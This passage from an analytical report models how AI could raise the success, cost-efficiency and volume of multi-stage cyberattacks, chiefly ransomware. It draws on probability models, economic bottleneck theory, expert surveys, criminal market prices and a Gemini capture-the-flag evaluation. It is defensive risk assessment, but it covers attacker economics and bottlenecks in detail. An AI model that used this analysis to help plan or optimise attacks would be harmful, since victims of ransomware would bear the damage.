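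Some links work in the other direction. A fast, conspicuous method may get an attacker through the first stage more often but also make defenders more likely to stop the attack at the second. Suppose half of attackers have a 90% chance of passing the first stage and a 10% chance of passing the second, and the other half have the reverse. The average chance at each stage is again 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but only 9% of attacks succeed.

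### Repeated tries and the chance of detection

An attacker who fails at a stage can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because the attacker fails only if every try fails. A stage that attackers pass 30% of the time in one try becomes one that they pass 83% of the time in five.

Retries help an attacker more when a failed stage can be repeated without losing earlier progress. If an attack has three independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, three complete attempts give a 33% chance that at least one succeeds. Allowing up to three tries at each stage raises the chance of success to 67%.

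Tries against the same target are rarely independent, though. In the mix of soft and hard targets, the average chance of success at one stage is 50%, so the retry formula gives 97% for five tries. The true figure is about 70%, because all five tries fail against 59% of hard targets. Variation between targets therefore makes the retry formula overstate the attacker's chances, even though it makes the product across stages understate them.

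Failed tries can also alert defenders. Let d be the chance that they catch the attacker after a failure and end the attack. An attacker with unlimited tries either succeeds at once, or fails unnoticed and is back in the same position. If S is the overall chance of success, then

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, so S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If each try has a 30% chance of success (p) and each failed try has a 20% chance of being detected and ending the attempt (d), the overall chance of success (S) is 0.3 / 0.44, or 68%. The first five tries already give 64%, so the rest add little. Raising the success rate per try also helps less than it would in a single-try test. Doubling p to 60% raises S from 68% to 88%, an uplift of 1.29, compared with 2 for a single try.

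AI could make each attempt take much less time and effort. In an invented example, a human intruder has time for two attempts, each with a 30% chance of success (p), and defenders have a 20% chance of catching the intruder after each failure (d). The human succeeds 47% of the time. An AI agent that could keep trying under the same conditions would succeed 68% of the time. But if the agent is clumsier and defenders catch it after half of its failures, its success rate drops to 46%, slightly below the human's. The real numbers would depend on both the agent and the network's monitoring. Simulations without defenders set d to zero, so the agent can keep trying with no risk of detection.

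Ransomware gangs can also retry by moving to another company. In the small-firm scenario, each gang makes 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of technical success, so about 13 succeed. If one company detects the gang, the gang usually loses only that attempt, unless the detection leads to arrests or the victim's warnings help other companies. If AI doubled the number of attempts but made each one easier to detect, halving its chance of success, the gang would still have about 13 technical successes a year.

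### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics reject estimates made by multiplying a long series of probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for cases where a forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a tiny number.

The main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction market prices implied 75%.

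Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015 but objects to the 50% given to the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, just as a network that has let an intruder through two stages is probably poorly defended. If half of candidates had a 90% chance of passing each stage and the other half had a 10% chance, a candidate of unknown type would have a 50% chance of passing any given stage but a 27% chance of passing all six. Forecasters who know this still struggle to apply it, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

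Another problem was that the sixth stage never took place, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and a motivated sceptic can always add more stages. Yudkowsky calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

Avoiding extreme estimates does not always lower the estimated chance of overall success. If attackers pass each of nine stages 95% of the time and experts say 80%, the product falls from 63% to 13%. But if attackers pass one of the nine only 5% of the time and experts say 20%, the true product is 3.3% and the experts' is 3.4%, because overrating the hard stage almost exactly cancels underrating the easy ones.

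Yudkowsky's other target was an estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death will one day live again. Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, he had put a low probability on simulating a brain on a computer being too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap computing. He saw no important alternative route to revival, but he conceded that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to a 75% chance of failing for unlisted reasons.

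Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that thinking through the steps counters the planning fallacy, people's habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. The other argument was that businesses routinely predict sales with conversion funnels, which multiply the share of people who pass each step towards a purchase. The method suits funnels well because a business can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, which most analysts of cyberattacks cannot do.

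Refusing to multiply probabilities can also lead to errors. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which a long list of alternative routes makes an event look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 9.6%. Someone who thinks 1% is too extreme and uses 10% for each route will get 65%.

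### Two estimates of nuclear terrorism

Analysts of nuclear terrorism had used the same method years earlier and reached very different answers. In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) listed 20 barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion, from finding poorly guarded uranium to setting off an untested bomb. He calculated that a group with a 50% chance of overcoming each barrier would succeed once in 1,048,576 attempts. He thought 50% was far too generous. At one in three, which he considered somewhat more realistic, the odds are about one in 3.5 billion.

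Matthew Bunn of Harvard used far fewer steps in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). In his example, a group tries to get a weapon or bomb material by outsider theft, insider theft, the black market or a gift from a state. Its chance of success is 20%, averaged over the four routes and weighted by how often a group would choose each. The group then has a 40% chance of making a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it, so 5.6% of attempts end in an explosion. With 0.6 attempts a year, the retry formula gives a 3.4% chance of an explosion each year and 29% over a decade. Bunn presented these values as one plausible set. Halving the chances of acquisition and of making a working bomb lowers the ten-year figure to 8%.

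Mueller and Bunn give a typical step similar odds. Three equal steps would need a 38% chance each to match Bunn's 5.6%, which lies between Mueller's one in three and one in two. Twenty equal steps would need 87% each. Most of the gap between their overall estimates therefore comes from the number of steps. Mueller notes that one of his barriers, that the stolen uranium must not be a scam, part of a police sting or of poor quality, could count as three. Splitting it that way at 50% each would turn one in a million into one in four million, even though the terrorists' task would be the same.

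Mueller tried to choose barriers that were effectively independent, but conceded that a few interact. For example, a group that values loyalty over skill is less likely to leak its plans but also less likely to build a working bomb. He argued that such links hardly matter, since even a thousandfold correction would leave odds of one in 3.5 million. But links can require a far larger correction. Suppose 1% of plots are good enough to pass each barrier 90% of the time, and the rest pass slightly less than a third of the time, which keeps the average at one in three. A plot of unknown quality then has about one chance in 820 of passing them all, more than four million times Mueller's figure. The odds therefore depend heavily on whether any group is that capable, which cannot be determined from an average for each barrier.

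Repeated attempts raise the odds of at least one success, but Mueller and Bunn both doubted that the chance of success would stay fixed from one attempt to the next. At 50% per barrier, a hundred attempts would give about one chance in 10,000 of at least one success. Mueller expected the odds to be lower, because each foiled plot would probably expose flaws that defenders would then fix. Bunn warned that terrorists also adapt and might respond to better security with more people, better weapons and cleverer tactics. The retry formula would therefore overstate the odds if defenders improved and understate them if terrorists did.

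Failure hurts ransomware gangs less than it hurts these plotters. Mueller contrasts terrorists, who might stake everything on a single bomb, with cocaine smugglers, who may lose 35 to 70% of their shipments and still make a profit, and gangs are closer to the smugglers. Gangs can also choose their victims. Bunn argues that the least secure nuclear sites account for most of the risk of theft, because thieves are more likely to pick them and to succeed there. A gang that could identify the soft targets in the earlier example would succeed 73% of the time instead of 36.5%, without improving at any of the three stages.

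Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two. They treat both as annual figures, although the lower one, from Mueller, was for a single attempt and the higher one, from the political scientist Graham Allison, was for a decade. They trace part of the problem to event trees, diagrams of successive steps that engineers developed for systems such as nuclear reactors. Terrorists change their plans, whereas machine parts have fairly stable failure rates. After airports installed metal detectors, for example, hijackings fell while hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose. Event trees also fix the order of the steps in advance and require analysts to assume probabilities for terrorists' choices, which are part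 of what the analysts are trying to find out.

Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", one with too little data for any probability to mean much, and that models of it are useful mainly for organising thought and locating disagreements. Their conclusion applies only partly to ransomware, because attacks are common enough for investigators to study how they succeed and fail. But the effect of a new AI model on each stage of an attack is much closer to a virtual risk, at least until criminals have used the model for some time.

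### Which way a long product errs

Multiplying the scores for separate stages underestimates an attack's chance of success if some attackers are more skilled or some targets are easier to attack at every stage, if attackers can retry, or if the list includes steps they could avoid. Counting the same failure twice has the same effect. Suppose security software stops 30% of attacks, and an analyst therefore lowers the scores for both execution and stealth to 70%. The product is 49%, although 70% of attacks get past the software. To prevent this, Murray and colleagues leave out steps that would fail only in ways already counted earlier in the chain.

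The product is too high if the list omits a necessary stage, if the tests had no defenders, or if something that helps at one stage hurts at another. Even a small extra risk of detection matters if it applies at every stage.

Dividing an attack into smaller steps can reduce these errors or make them worse. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But experts may picture a different method at each step, and Murray and colleagues warn that their combined answers may then describe an attack that couldn't happen.

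Checking stage estimates one at a time catches only some mistakes. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and tests only for isolated errors. A reviewer could find every estimate plausible even if the whole set were slightly too low.

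## The hardest stage as a limit on success, cost and volume

An AI model that makes one stage of an attack twice as good may double the attacker's chance of success, save a little money or change nothing. Suppose an attack has two stages, breaking in and spreading through the network, which work 40% and 50% of the time. Doubling the success rate of breaking in doubles end-to-end success, from 20% to 40%. If breaking in costs $1,000 and spreading costs $4,000, halving the cost of breaking in reduces the total from $5,000 to $4,500, a saving of 10%. Now suppose the attacker can break into 20 companies a month but has the staff to spread through only five networks. Even if AI raises the number of break-ins to 40, the attacker can still complete only five attacks a month.

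Probabilities multiply, costs and working time add, and the slowest stage limits the number of attacks.

### O-ring production

The best-known economic model of work that a single mistake can ruin comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. Leaving out capital, Kremer's formula for a product that takes n tasks is

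expected output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

Here B is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake, and each q is the average share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time or one who always takes 5% off its value.

The O-ring model is the same multiplicative model, with workers in place of attack stages. Its formula produces both compounding and bottlenecks, although people often cite it as an example of a bottleneck. Suppose an attacker passes two stages 50% of the time each and a third 5% of the time, so that 1.25% of attacks succeed. Perfecting the two easier stages quadruples that rate to 5%. If the attacker already passed each of them 90% of the time, perfecting them would raise success only from 4.05% to 5%. The hard stage caps success at 5% in both cases, but it becomes a strict bottleneck only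 when the other stages have little room left to improve. An AI model that gets steadily better at every stage except one would therefore produce large compound gains at first and small ones later.

Kremer's model also implies that skill at one task adds more to the final result when the other tasks go well. Raising an attacker's success rate at lateral movement by ten percentage points adds nine points to end-to-end success if the attacker passes all the other stages 90% of the time, but only one point if the attacker passes them 10% of the time. Firms that already employ good people therefore gain most from hiring another, so the best workers end up working together. Something similar may happen in ransomware. Experts in the study by Murray and colleagues said that the groups renting out ransomware also buy access to networks and give the better-defended ones to their better affiliates.

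One of Kremer's assumptions, that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, fits cyberattacks less well. An attacker who can retry a stage cheaply and unnoticed can make up for poor quality with more attempts.

Kremer also considers tasks done in sequence, where a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. For example, Rembrandt painted the face and hands after his assistants had prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure. In the two-stage attack above, the gang spends $1,000 on every attempt and another $4,000 on the 40% that get in, an average of $2,600 per attempt. One attempt in five succeeds, so each success costs $13,000. Doubling the chance of either breaking in or spreading would double end-to-end success. Doubling the chance of breaking in lowers the cost per success to $10,500, because the gang pays for the second stage twice as often. Doubling the chance of spreading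 lowers it to $6,500.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a hacker has ten hours for two stages, and each hour spent on a stage adds ten percentage points to the chance of passing it. Splitting the time equally gives a 50% chance at each stage and 25% overall. If AI takes over one stage and passes it 50% of the time, the hacker can spend all ten hours on the other and pass it every time, so the overall chance doubles to 50%. A test of the automated stage alone would show no uplift, because the AI passes it no more often than the hacker did.

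The AI could even be worse than the hacker at that stage and still help. If it succeeded at the stage 30% of the time, it would raise overall success from 25% to 30%, but at 20% the hacker would do better without it. A small improvement in a model can therefore lead attackers to start using it for a whole stage. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the return to automating others, and that adding up tasks' exposure to AI misses this. They write about ordinary jobs, but averaging an AI model's scores across attack stages has the same problem.

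### Weak links in the economy

Economists who study AI and growth use a related formula for quantities. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write total output Y in terms of the output of each task, Y₁ to Yₙ:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Tasks are "weak links" when σ is below 1. Total output then stays below the output of the scarcest task, no matter how much the other tasks increase.

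At σ = ½ the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + … + 1/Yₙ, which is the rule for adding working time. A hacker who could spend a month either breaking into ten networks or searching 40 for valuable files needs a tenth of a month to break into each network and a fortieth to search it. That hacker can do both at eight companies a month. If AI makes the searching instant, the number rises only to ten. As σ falls towards zero, the formula approaches the strict weakest-link model, in which total output equals the lowest output of any single task. As σ approaches 1, a version with weights on the tasks approaches a product of the task outputs.

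The ceilings have different causes, though. Jones and Tonetti's model has a ceiling because plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. End-to-end success is a product of the stages' success probabilities, so doubling any one of them doubles the total, and the total has a ceiling only because no probability can exceed 100%.

Victims have weak links too. A company may be unable to ship anything if an attacker disables only its ordering system. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can do a great deal of harm. He gives hacking the financial system as an example. This argument concerns the damage from a successful attack, and attackers still have to complete every stage to cause it.

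### What each stage costs

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is a sharp drop in the money, time or expertise needed for stages that used to require a lot of them. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take experts months. They propose tracking such changes the way statisticians track inflation, with a regularly updated basket of typical attacks.

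To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident records from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its security firm. The attempts came from more than 20 countries. They included researching published software flaws, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and picking out sensitive documents from large collections. The researchers settled on seven types of attack:

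- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

These attack types were chosen partly because AI seemed likely to help with them, so they can't show how much AI helps with cyberattacks in general. The 12,000 records show where attackers tried AI, but not where it worked.

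The cost figures come from a separate survey of ten offensive security experts at Google. They estimated what it would take a cyber expert of median skill at Google, working without AI, to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Each expert took two cases and estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each stage of the kill chain. Seven cases had two experts each, and the other six had one. Each expert then saw a colleague's estimates or comments, and those who shared a case could revise their figures. The researchers converted working time to dollars at $500,000 a year and called any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources a bottleneck.

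The last column below shows how many times cheaper an attack with average cost shares would become if that stage were free.

| Stage | Cases where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost | Attack becomes cheaper by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 | 1.56× |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 | 1.24× |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 | 1.21× |
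| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 | 1.11× |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 | 1.09× |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 | 1.07× |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 | 1.03× |

If a stage accounts for a share s of an attack's cost and AI makes that stage k times cheaper, the whole attack becomes 1 / (1 − s + s/k) times cheaper. Making weaponization ten times cheaper makes the attack 1.48 times cheaper. Making it free would make the attack only 1.56 times cheaper, so most of the possible saving comes well before the stage is free. If reconnaissance were free too, the attack would be 2.2 times cheaper. If every stage except weaponization were free, the attack would still cost more than a third of its original cost.

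None of these stages is a strict bottleneck for cost, because a saving at any stage lowers the total. The 10% threshold is also low, because a stage can count as a bottleneck with less than an equal share of the cost, which is about 14% with seven stages. Eliminating the cost of a stage at exactly 10% would cut the total by only 10%. The counts in the table add up to 34, or between two and three bottlenecks per attack. Costs were spread more evenly in the large data breaches than in the other attacks.

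SolarWinds also distorts the averages. Without it, the average cost of actions on objectives drops from $525,000 to $16,500, and the stage's share of the total drops from 17.6% to 11%. If the averages cover all 13 cases, about 97% of the estimated cost of SolarWinds was in that stage. Such a case distorts dollar averages more than percentage shares. By the dollar averages in the table, weaponization accounts for only a quarter of the total, and making it free would lower the total by a factor of 1.33 instead of 1.56.

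The money AI saves by reducing labour also depends on the attacker's salary. At Google's rate of $500,000 a year, a working day costs about $2,000. Murray and colleagues assumed $30,000 a year for a Russian cyber professional, or about $120 a day. Suppose one stage takes 50 days of work and another takes $20,000 worth of servers. Labour makes up 83% of the combined cost at Google's rate but only 23% at the Russian rate, where the servers become the larger expense. AI that saves labour would therefore save much less money at the Russian rate.

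Most of the 13 attacks also differ from ordinary ransomware. An affiliate that rents its ransomware from another group doesn't pay to develop it, so weaponization probably takes a smaller share of its costs. The survey gives good reason to examine weaponization and reconnaissance in elaborate, high-impact attacks, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to a gang attacking small firms.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks chosen to match the bottlenecks. Gemini solved 11 tasks: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and attribution, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting software flaws. It often made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations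 of a plan that had failed. The researchers concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Even a current score would be hard to convert into a saving, because the saving depends partly on the attacker's skill. If a model does 30% of the work of weaponization for free, a skilled attacker saves at most 30% of that stage's cost, or about 11% of the cost of an average attack, and less if they have to check the model's output. A beginner who can't do the other 70% still has no weapon, so the same score could mean no uplift for them.

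### How many attacks a gang can attempt

For volume, the best worked example is the estimate by Murray and colleagues of how much effort a ransomware gang spends on each small firm. They assumed that half of attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 days

They rounded this up to five. Six of the gang's ten members work on attacks, while the others look after tools and servers. Working five days a week, those six could attempt six attacks a week. Murray and colleagues thought this was too many for a group of ten and expected some members to lose time waiting for others, so they halved the figure to three a week, or about 150 a year. Their final estimate of 200 also took into account two higher estimates, 350 based on known successes and 400 based on how many attempts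 a gang might need to get paid about once a month and stay motivated.

The ten-day attempts take up 59% of the gang's effort, while the half of all attempts that fail on the first day take up only 12%. If AI did the first day's work on every attempt, average effort would fall to 3.25 days, and the same staff could make 31% more attempts. Halving the work after the first day instead would allow 62% more. Murray and colleagues thought the slow parts were choosing victims from scan results, gaining administrator rights, moving through the network, finding backups, deploying the ransomware and negotiating. Copying and encrypting files takes less staff time because software does most of it.

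Making attacks more reliable can reduce the number a gang has time to attempt, because attempts that don't fail early take longer. Suppose AI cuts the share of attempts that fail on the first day from 50% to 25%, and that half of the rest take five days and half take ten. The share that last ten days rises from 25% to 37.5%, an uplift of 1.5 in the multiplicative model. But the average attempt now takes 5.9 days instead of 4.25, so a gang with no spare time can make only 72% as many attempts. The number of ten-day attempts therefore rises by 8.5%.

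The result is different if staff time isn't what limits the gang. Three attempts a week at 4.25 days each use less than 13 of the 30 available working days. If the gang cannot manage more than three attacks at once, coordination is a strict bottleneck, and AI that saves labour adds no attacks. But the gang has time to follow up the extra break-ins, so the number of ten-day attempts rises by the full 50%. The same AI model could therefore increase successes by 8.5% or 50%, depending on a management limit that no hacking test measures.

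AI might ease that limit too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that the gains from automation depend on both how many steps suit AI and whether those steps are adjacent. They found that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. In a ransomware attack, an agent that could gain administrator rights, map the network and move through it without a break would spare the gang several handovers between people. An agent that could do three scattered steps might save as much labour but leave most of the coordination in place.

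The experts in the ransomware study disagreed about what limits the number of attacks. Some of the human experts thought that finding flaws and writing exploits took the most time, and that AI could drastically reduce that time. Others doubted that gangs would want to make many more attacks, given the attention they would attract. The simulated experts also mentioned that people would need to check the AI's work. Their most likely figure for attempts per gang rose from the baseline of 200 to 215 with AI of late 2025, and to 250 with AI that solves nearly all the benchmark tasks. These increases of 8% and 25% are small for a technology that could save so much working time. They make sense only if something other than labour limits the number of attacks, and nobody has measured whether it does.

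### When the bottleneck moves

One objection is that bottlenecks don't last. Once AI speeds up the slowest stage, another becomes the slowest, and AI may speed that up too.

Although the costs of the stages add, savings at different stages reinforce one another, because making one stage cheaper increases the other stages' share of the remaining cost. In the Google survey, reconnaissance accounts for 19% of the cost of an average attack, but 30% of what remains once weaponization is free. Free reconnaissance would therefore cut the cost of the original attack by a factor of 1.24 and the cost of the remaining attack by a factor of 1.43. An evaluator who measured each saving separately and multiplied them would get a combined factor of 1.93 instead of the true 2.2.

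The effect of AI on volume depends largely on whether people can switch jobs. Suppose each attack takes two days of breaking in and one day of searching the network, and a gang has three specialists for each job. In a five-day week, they can complete 7.5 attacks. If AI halves the time needed to break in, they can complete 15. If AI halves it again, they still complete 15, because the searchers are already working full time. A gang of six people who can all do both jobs would go from 10 attacks to 15 and then 20. The weakest-link model fits the specialists, while the flexible gang's output depends on the total working time each attack takes. An AI tool that taught the specialists each other's jobs could remove the bottleneck without speeding up either stage.

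Economists and AI forecasters disagree about growth in a similar way. Jones and Tonetti accept that automation speeds up further automation, but in their model growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. If AI continues historical patterns, annual growth reaches just 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve as fast as the computer industry, the explosion comes around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner, which is the main reason *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

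An attack has far fewer stages than an economy has tasks, so AI could reach the last remaining ones much sooner. The human experts expected success at some stages to rise suddenly. They thought weak models would hardly help with initial access, while models that could exploit difficult flaws might bring success close to 100%. For attacks on large critical infrastructure sites, such as energy or water facilities, the simulated experts likewise expected little help from late-2025 AI but considerable help from a model that could write sophisticated exploits. If both groups are right, years of small gains at a stage are poor evidence that it will remain a bottleneck.

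But some limits depend on the victim or on other criminals. In the simulated experts' responses, no level of AI ability would get an intruder into a properly isolated part of a network. That seems too strong, since a better attacker might find a mistake in the isolation, but a backup with no connection to the network is a real obstacle. Some human experts thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate was being accepted by a ransomware group, and mentioned that LockBit, once the largest, had asked for a one-bitcoin deposit. Attackers also only partly control whether a victim pays. AI could remove most technical bottlenecks without removing these limits.

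Attackers also change their methods when a stage becomes harder or cheaper. Murray and colleagues cite figures from the security company Secureworks showing that the average time ransomware intruders spent in a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks attributed this to better detection, which had pushed criminals towards simpler and quicker attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues expect AI to prompt similar changes, so they want to keep updating their basket. A fixed basket would understate the fall in costs, because attackers would move towards whatever AI had made cheap. For example, attackers will prefer a method that costs $100,000 to one that achieves the same goal for $120,000. If AI halved the cost of the second method, they could achieve the goal for $60,000, but a basket containing only the first would show no change.

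## Replacing, buying or skipping a stage

Under the substitution model, attackers who are weak at one stage can use an AI model in place of the skill they lack, buy what they need from someone else, or choose a route that skips the stage. How much AI helps at a stage therefore depends on what the attacker could already do, buy or avoid.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, from Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links, also describes how users respond to prices. If σ is 2 and one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a user who keeps costs as low as possible will use about 2% more of it relative to the other. For two inputs X₁ and X₂ with equal weights, the constant-elasticity formula is

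Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ falls towards 0, this version also approaches the weakest-link rule.

As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0, and X^ρ is close to 1 + ρ log X. So log Y approaches the average of log X₁ and log X₂, and Y approaches √(X₁X₂), the square root of the result under the multiplicative rule. Doubling one input doubles the product X₁X₂ but multiplies Y by only √2, about 1.41.

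As σ grows without limit, ρ approaches 1 and Y becomes the ordinary average of the inputs, so their contributions simply add.

Suppose an attacker scores 10 at one stage and 40 at another, and AI doubles one of the scores.

| Elasticity | Rule | Scores of 10 and 40 | Weaker score doubled | Stronger score doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Weakest link | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | Multiplicative | 20 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
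| Very large | Additive | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Only under the additive rule does doubling the stronger score add more than doubling the weaker one, because the attacker can lean on it.

A single attack can involve more than one elasticity of substitution (σ). A gang can break into a network itself or buy access from a broker, and the two are close substitutes. But breaking in is not a close substitute for getting paid, because no number of break-ins makes up for victims who never pay. It makes sense to combine the interchangeable inputs within each stage before multiplying across stages, as Murray and colleagues do with their OR and CHOICE nodes. Estimating σ would be harder, because it would require observing how attackers' choices change with prices, and the available figures for criminal prices differ widely.

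### What attackers can already buy

Initial access brokers break into organisations and sell the way in, often as a working remote login. According to The Record, the monitoring firm Darkweb IQ found that the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, with more access on offer than buyers wanted. The training organisation SANS cites an average of about $671 for 2025.

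*Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, reports a very different figure, an average asking price of $113,275 on five criminal forums in the second half of 2025, compared with $2,726 a year earlier. Much of the increase probably comes from the choice of forums, since Rapid7 had added two. One of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest prices. The average was almost $6,400 on the other, RAMP, an invitation-only forum where ransomware affiliates do business. These are also asking prices, for victims whose revenue the sellers put at $3.2 billion on average. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that 39% of offers in the earlier period cost between $500 and $1,000. A few hundred dollars for ordinary access and several thousand for a large company seems a more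 reasonable guide than the new average.

One purchase can cover several stages. Of the listings where Rapid7 could identify the privileges on offer, 32% included administrator rights over the victim's whole Windows network, so the buyer would not need to break in or escalate privileges.

Many deals for access to a victim's network never reach a forum. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations, reports that 30% of ransomware cases in 2025 began with an earlier compromise by another group, up from 15% in 2024 (Kutscher, 2026). The median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Hand-offs can be this fast because the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware from the start. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that this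 bypasses forum sales, so forum prices describe only part of the market.

Affiliates can rent ransomware for the later stages. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's annual assessment of internet crime, describes the offers. Public programmes let almost anyone sign up. Besides the ransomware, they may provide tools for copying data out, a website for publishing it, negotiators and help with laundering the money. Qilin, one of the largest, lets affiliates keep 80–85% of each ransom. Access to LockBit 5.0 costs about $500, far less than the one-bitcoin deposit LockBit once asked for. The group DragonForce will analyse stolen files and write call scripts and letters to pressure the victim, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom.

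Other programmes are harder to join. Semi-closed groups recruit affiliates they consider skilled and trustworthy, while closed groups such as Cl0p write their own malware and carry out their own attacks. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of the previous year's cases, reports that police operations have also made some groups more careful about whom they accept. A newcomer with $500 can therefore rent ransomware but may not be able to work with the best groups.

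Laundering is a large industry of its own. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks. These totals cover all kinds of crime, and ransoms are only a small part of them.

State-linked groups also buy criminal services. Europol describes them as ordinary customers who use these services for data theft, ransomware and disruption. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* adds that these groups share hosting, proxy networks and programs for delivering malware with criminals who are after money.

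### Who gains from AI at a stage that is for sale

If an attacker can already buy a stage, AI that does it equally well is worth at most the price it saves. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025. Ransoms that year totaled $820 million, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Free access would therefore have saved criminals less than 2% of their ransom income. The true share is probably higher, because Chainalysis cannot identify every broker's account and some brokers take a cut of the ransom instead of a fee.

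In the baseline for ransomware against small firms, an attacker who is already inside has a 3.2% chance of getting paid, and the average payment is $550,000. Access is therefore worth about $17,600 in expected ransom, or $14,100 to an affiliate who keeps 80%. If a broker charges $439 for access, that is only 3% of the affiliate's expected share, so replacing the broker with an AI model would hardly change the affiliate's profit. It would change the profit a great deal if access cost $6,400, which is 45% of that share. Access to small firms is likely to sell for close to the lower price.

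People without contacts, money or a reputation on the forums have more to gain from AI help. An invented attack has three stages: getting into a company's network, spreading through it and copying files out. An AI tool gets any attacker in 60% of the time but doesn't help with the other stages. Attackers try it first and use their usual method if it fails. In this example, the two attempts are independent and failures go unnoticed.

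| Attacker | Usual chance of getting in | Chance of passing the other two stages | End-to-end success without AI | With AI | Uplift in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 3.1% | 12.4× |
| Affiliate with no broker | 40% | 40% | 16% | 30.4% | 1.9× |
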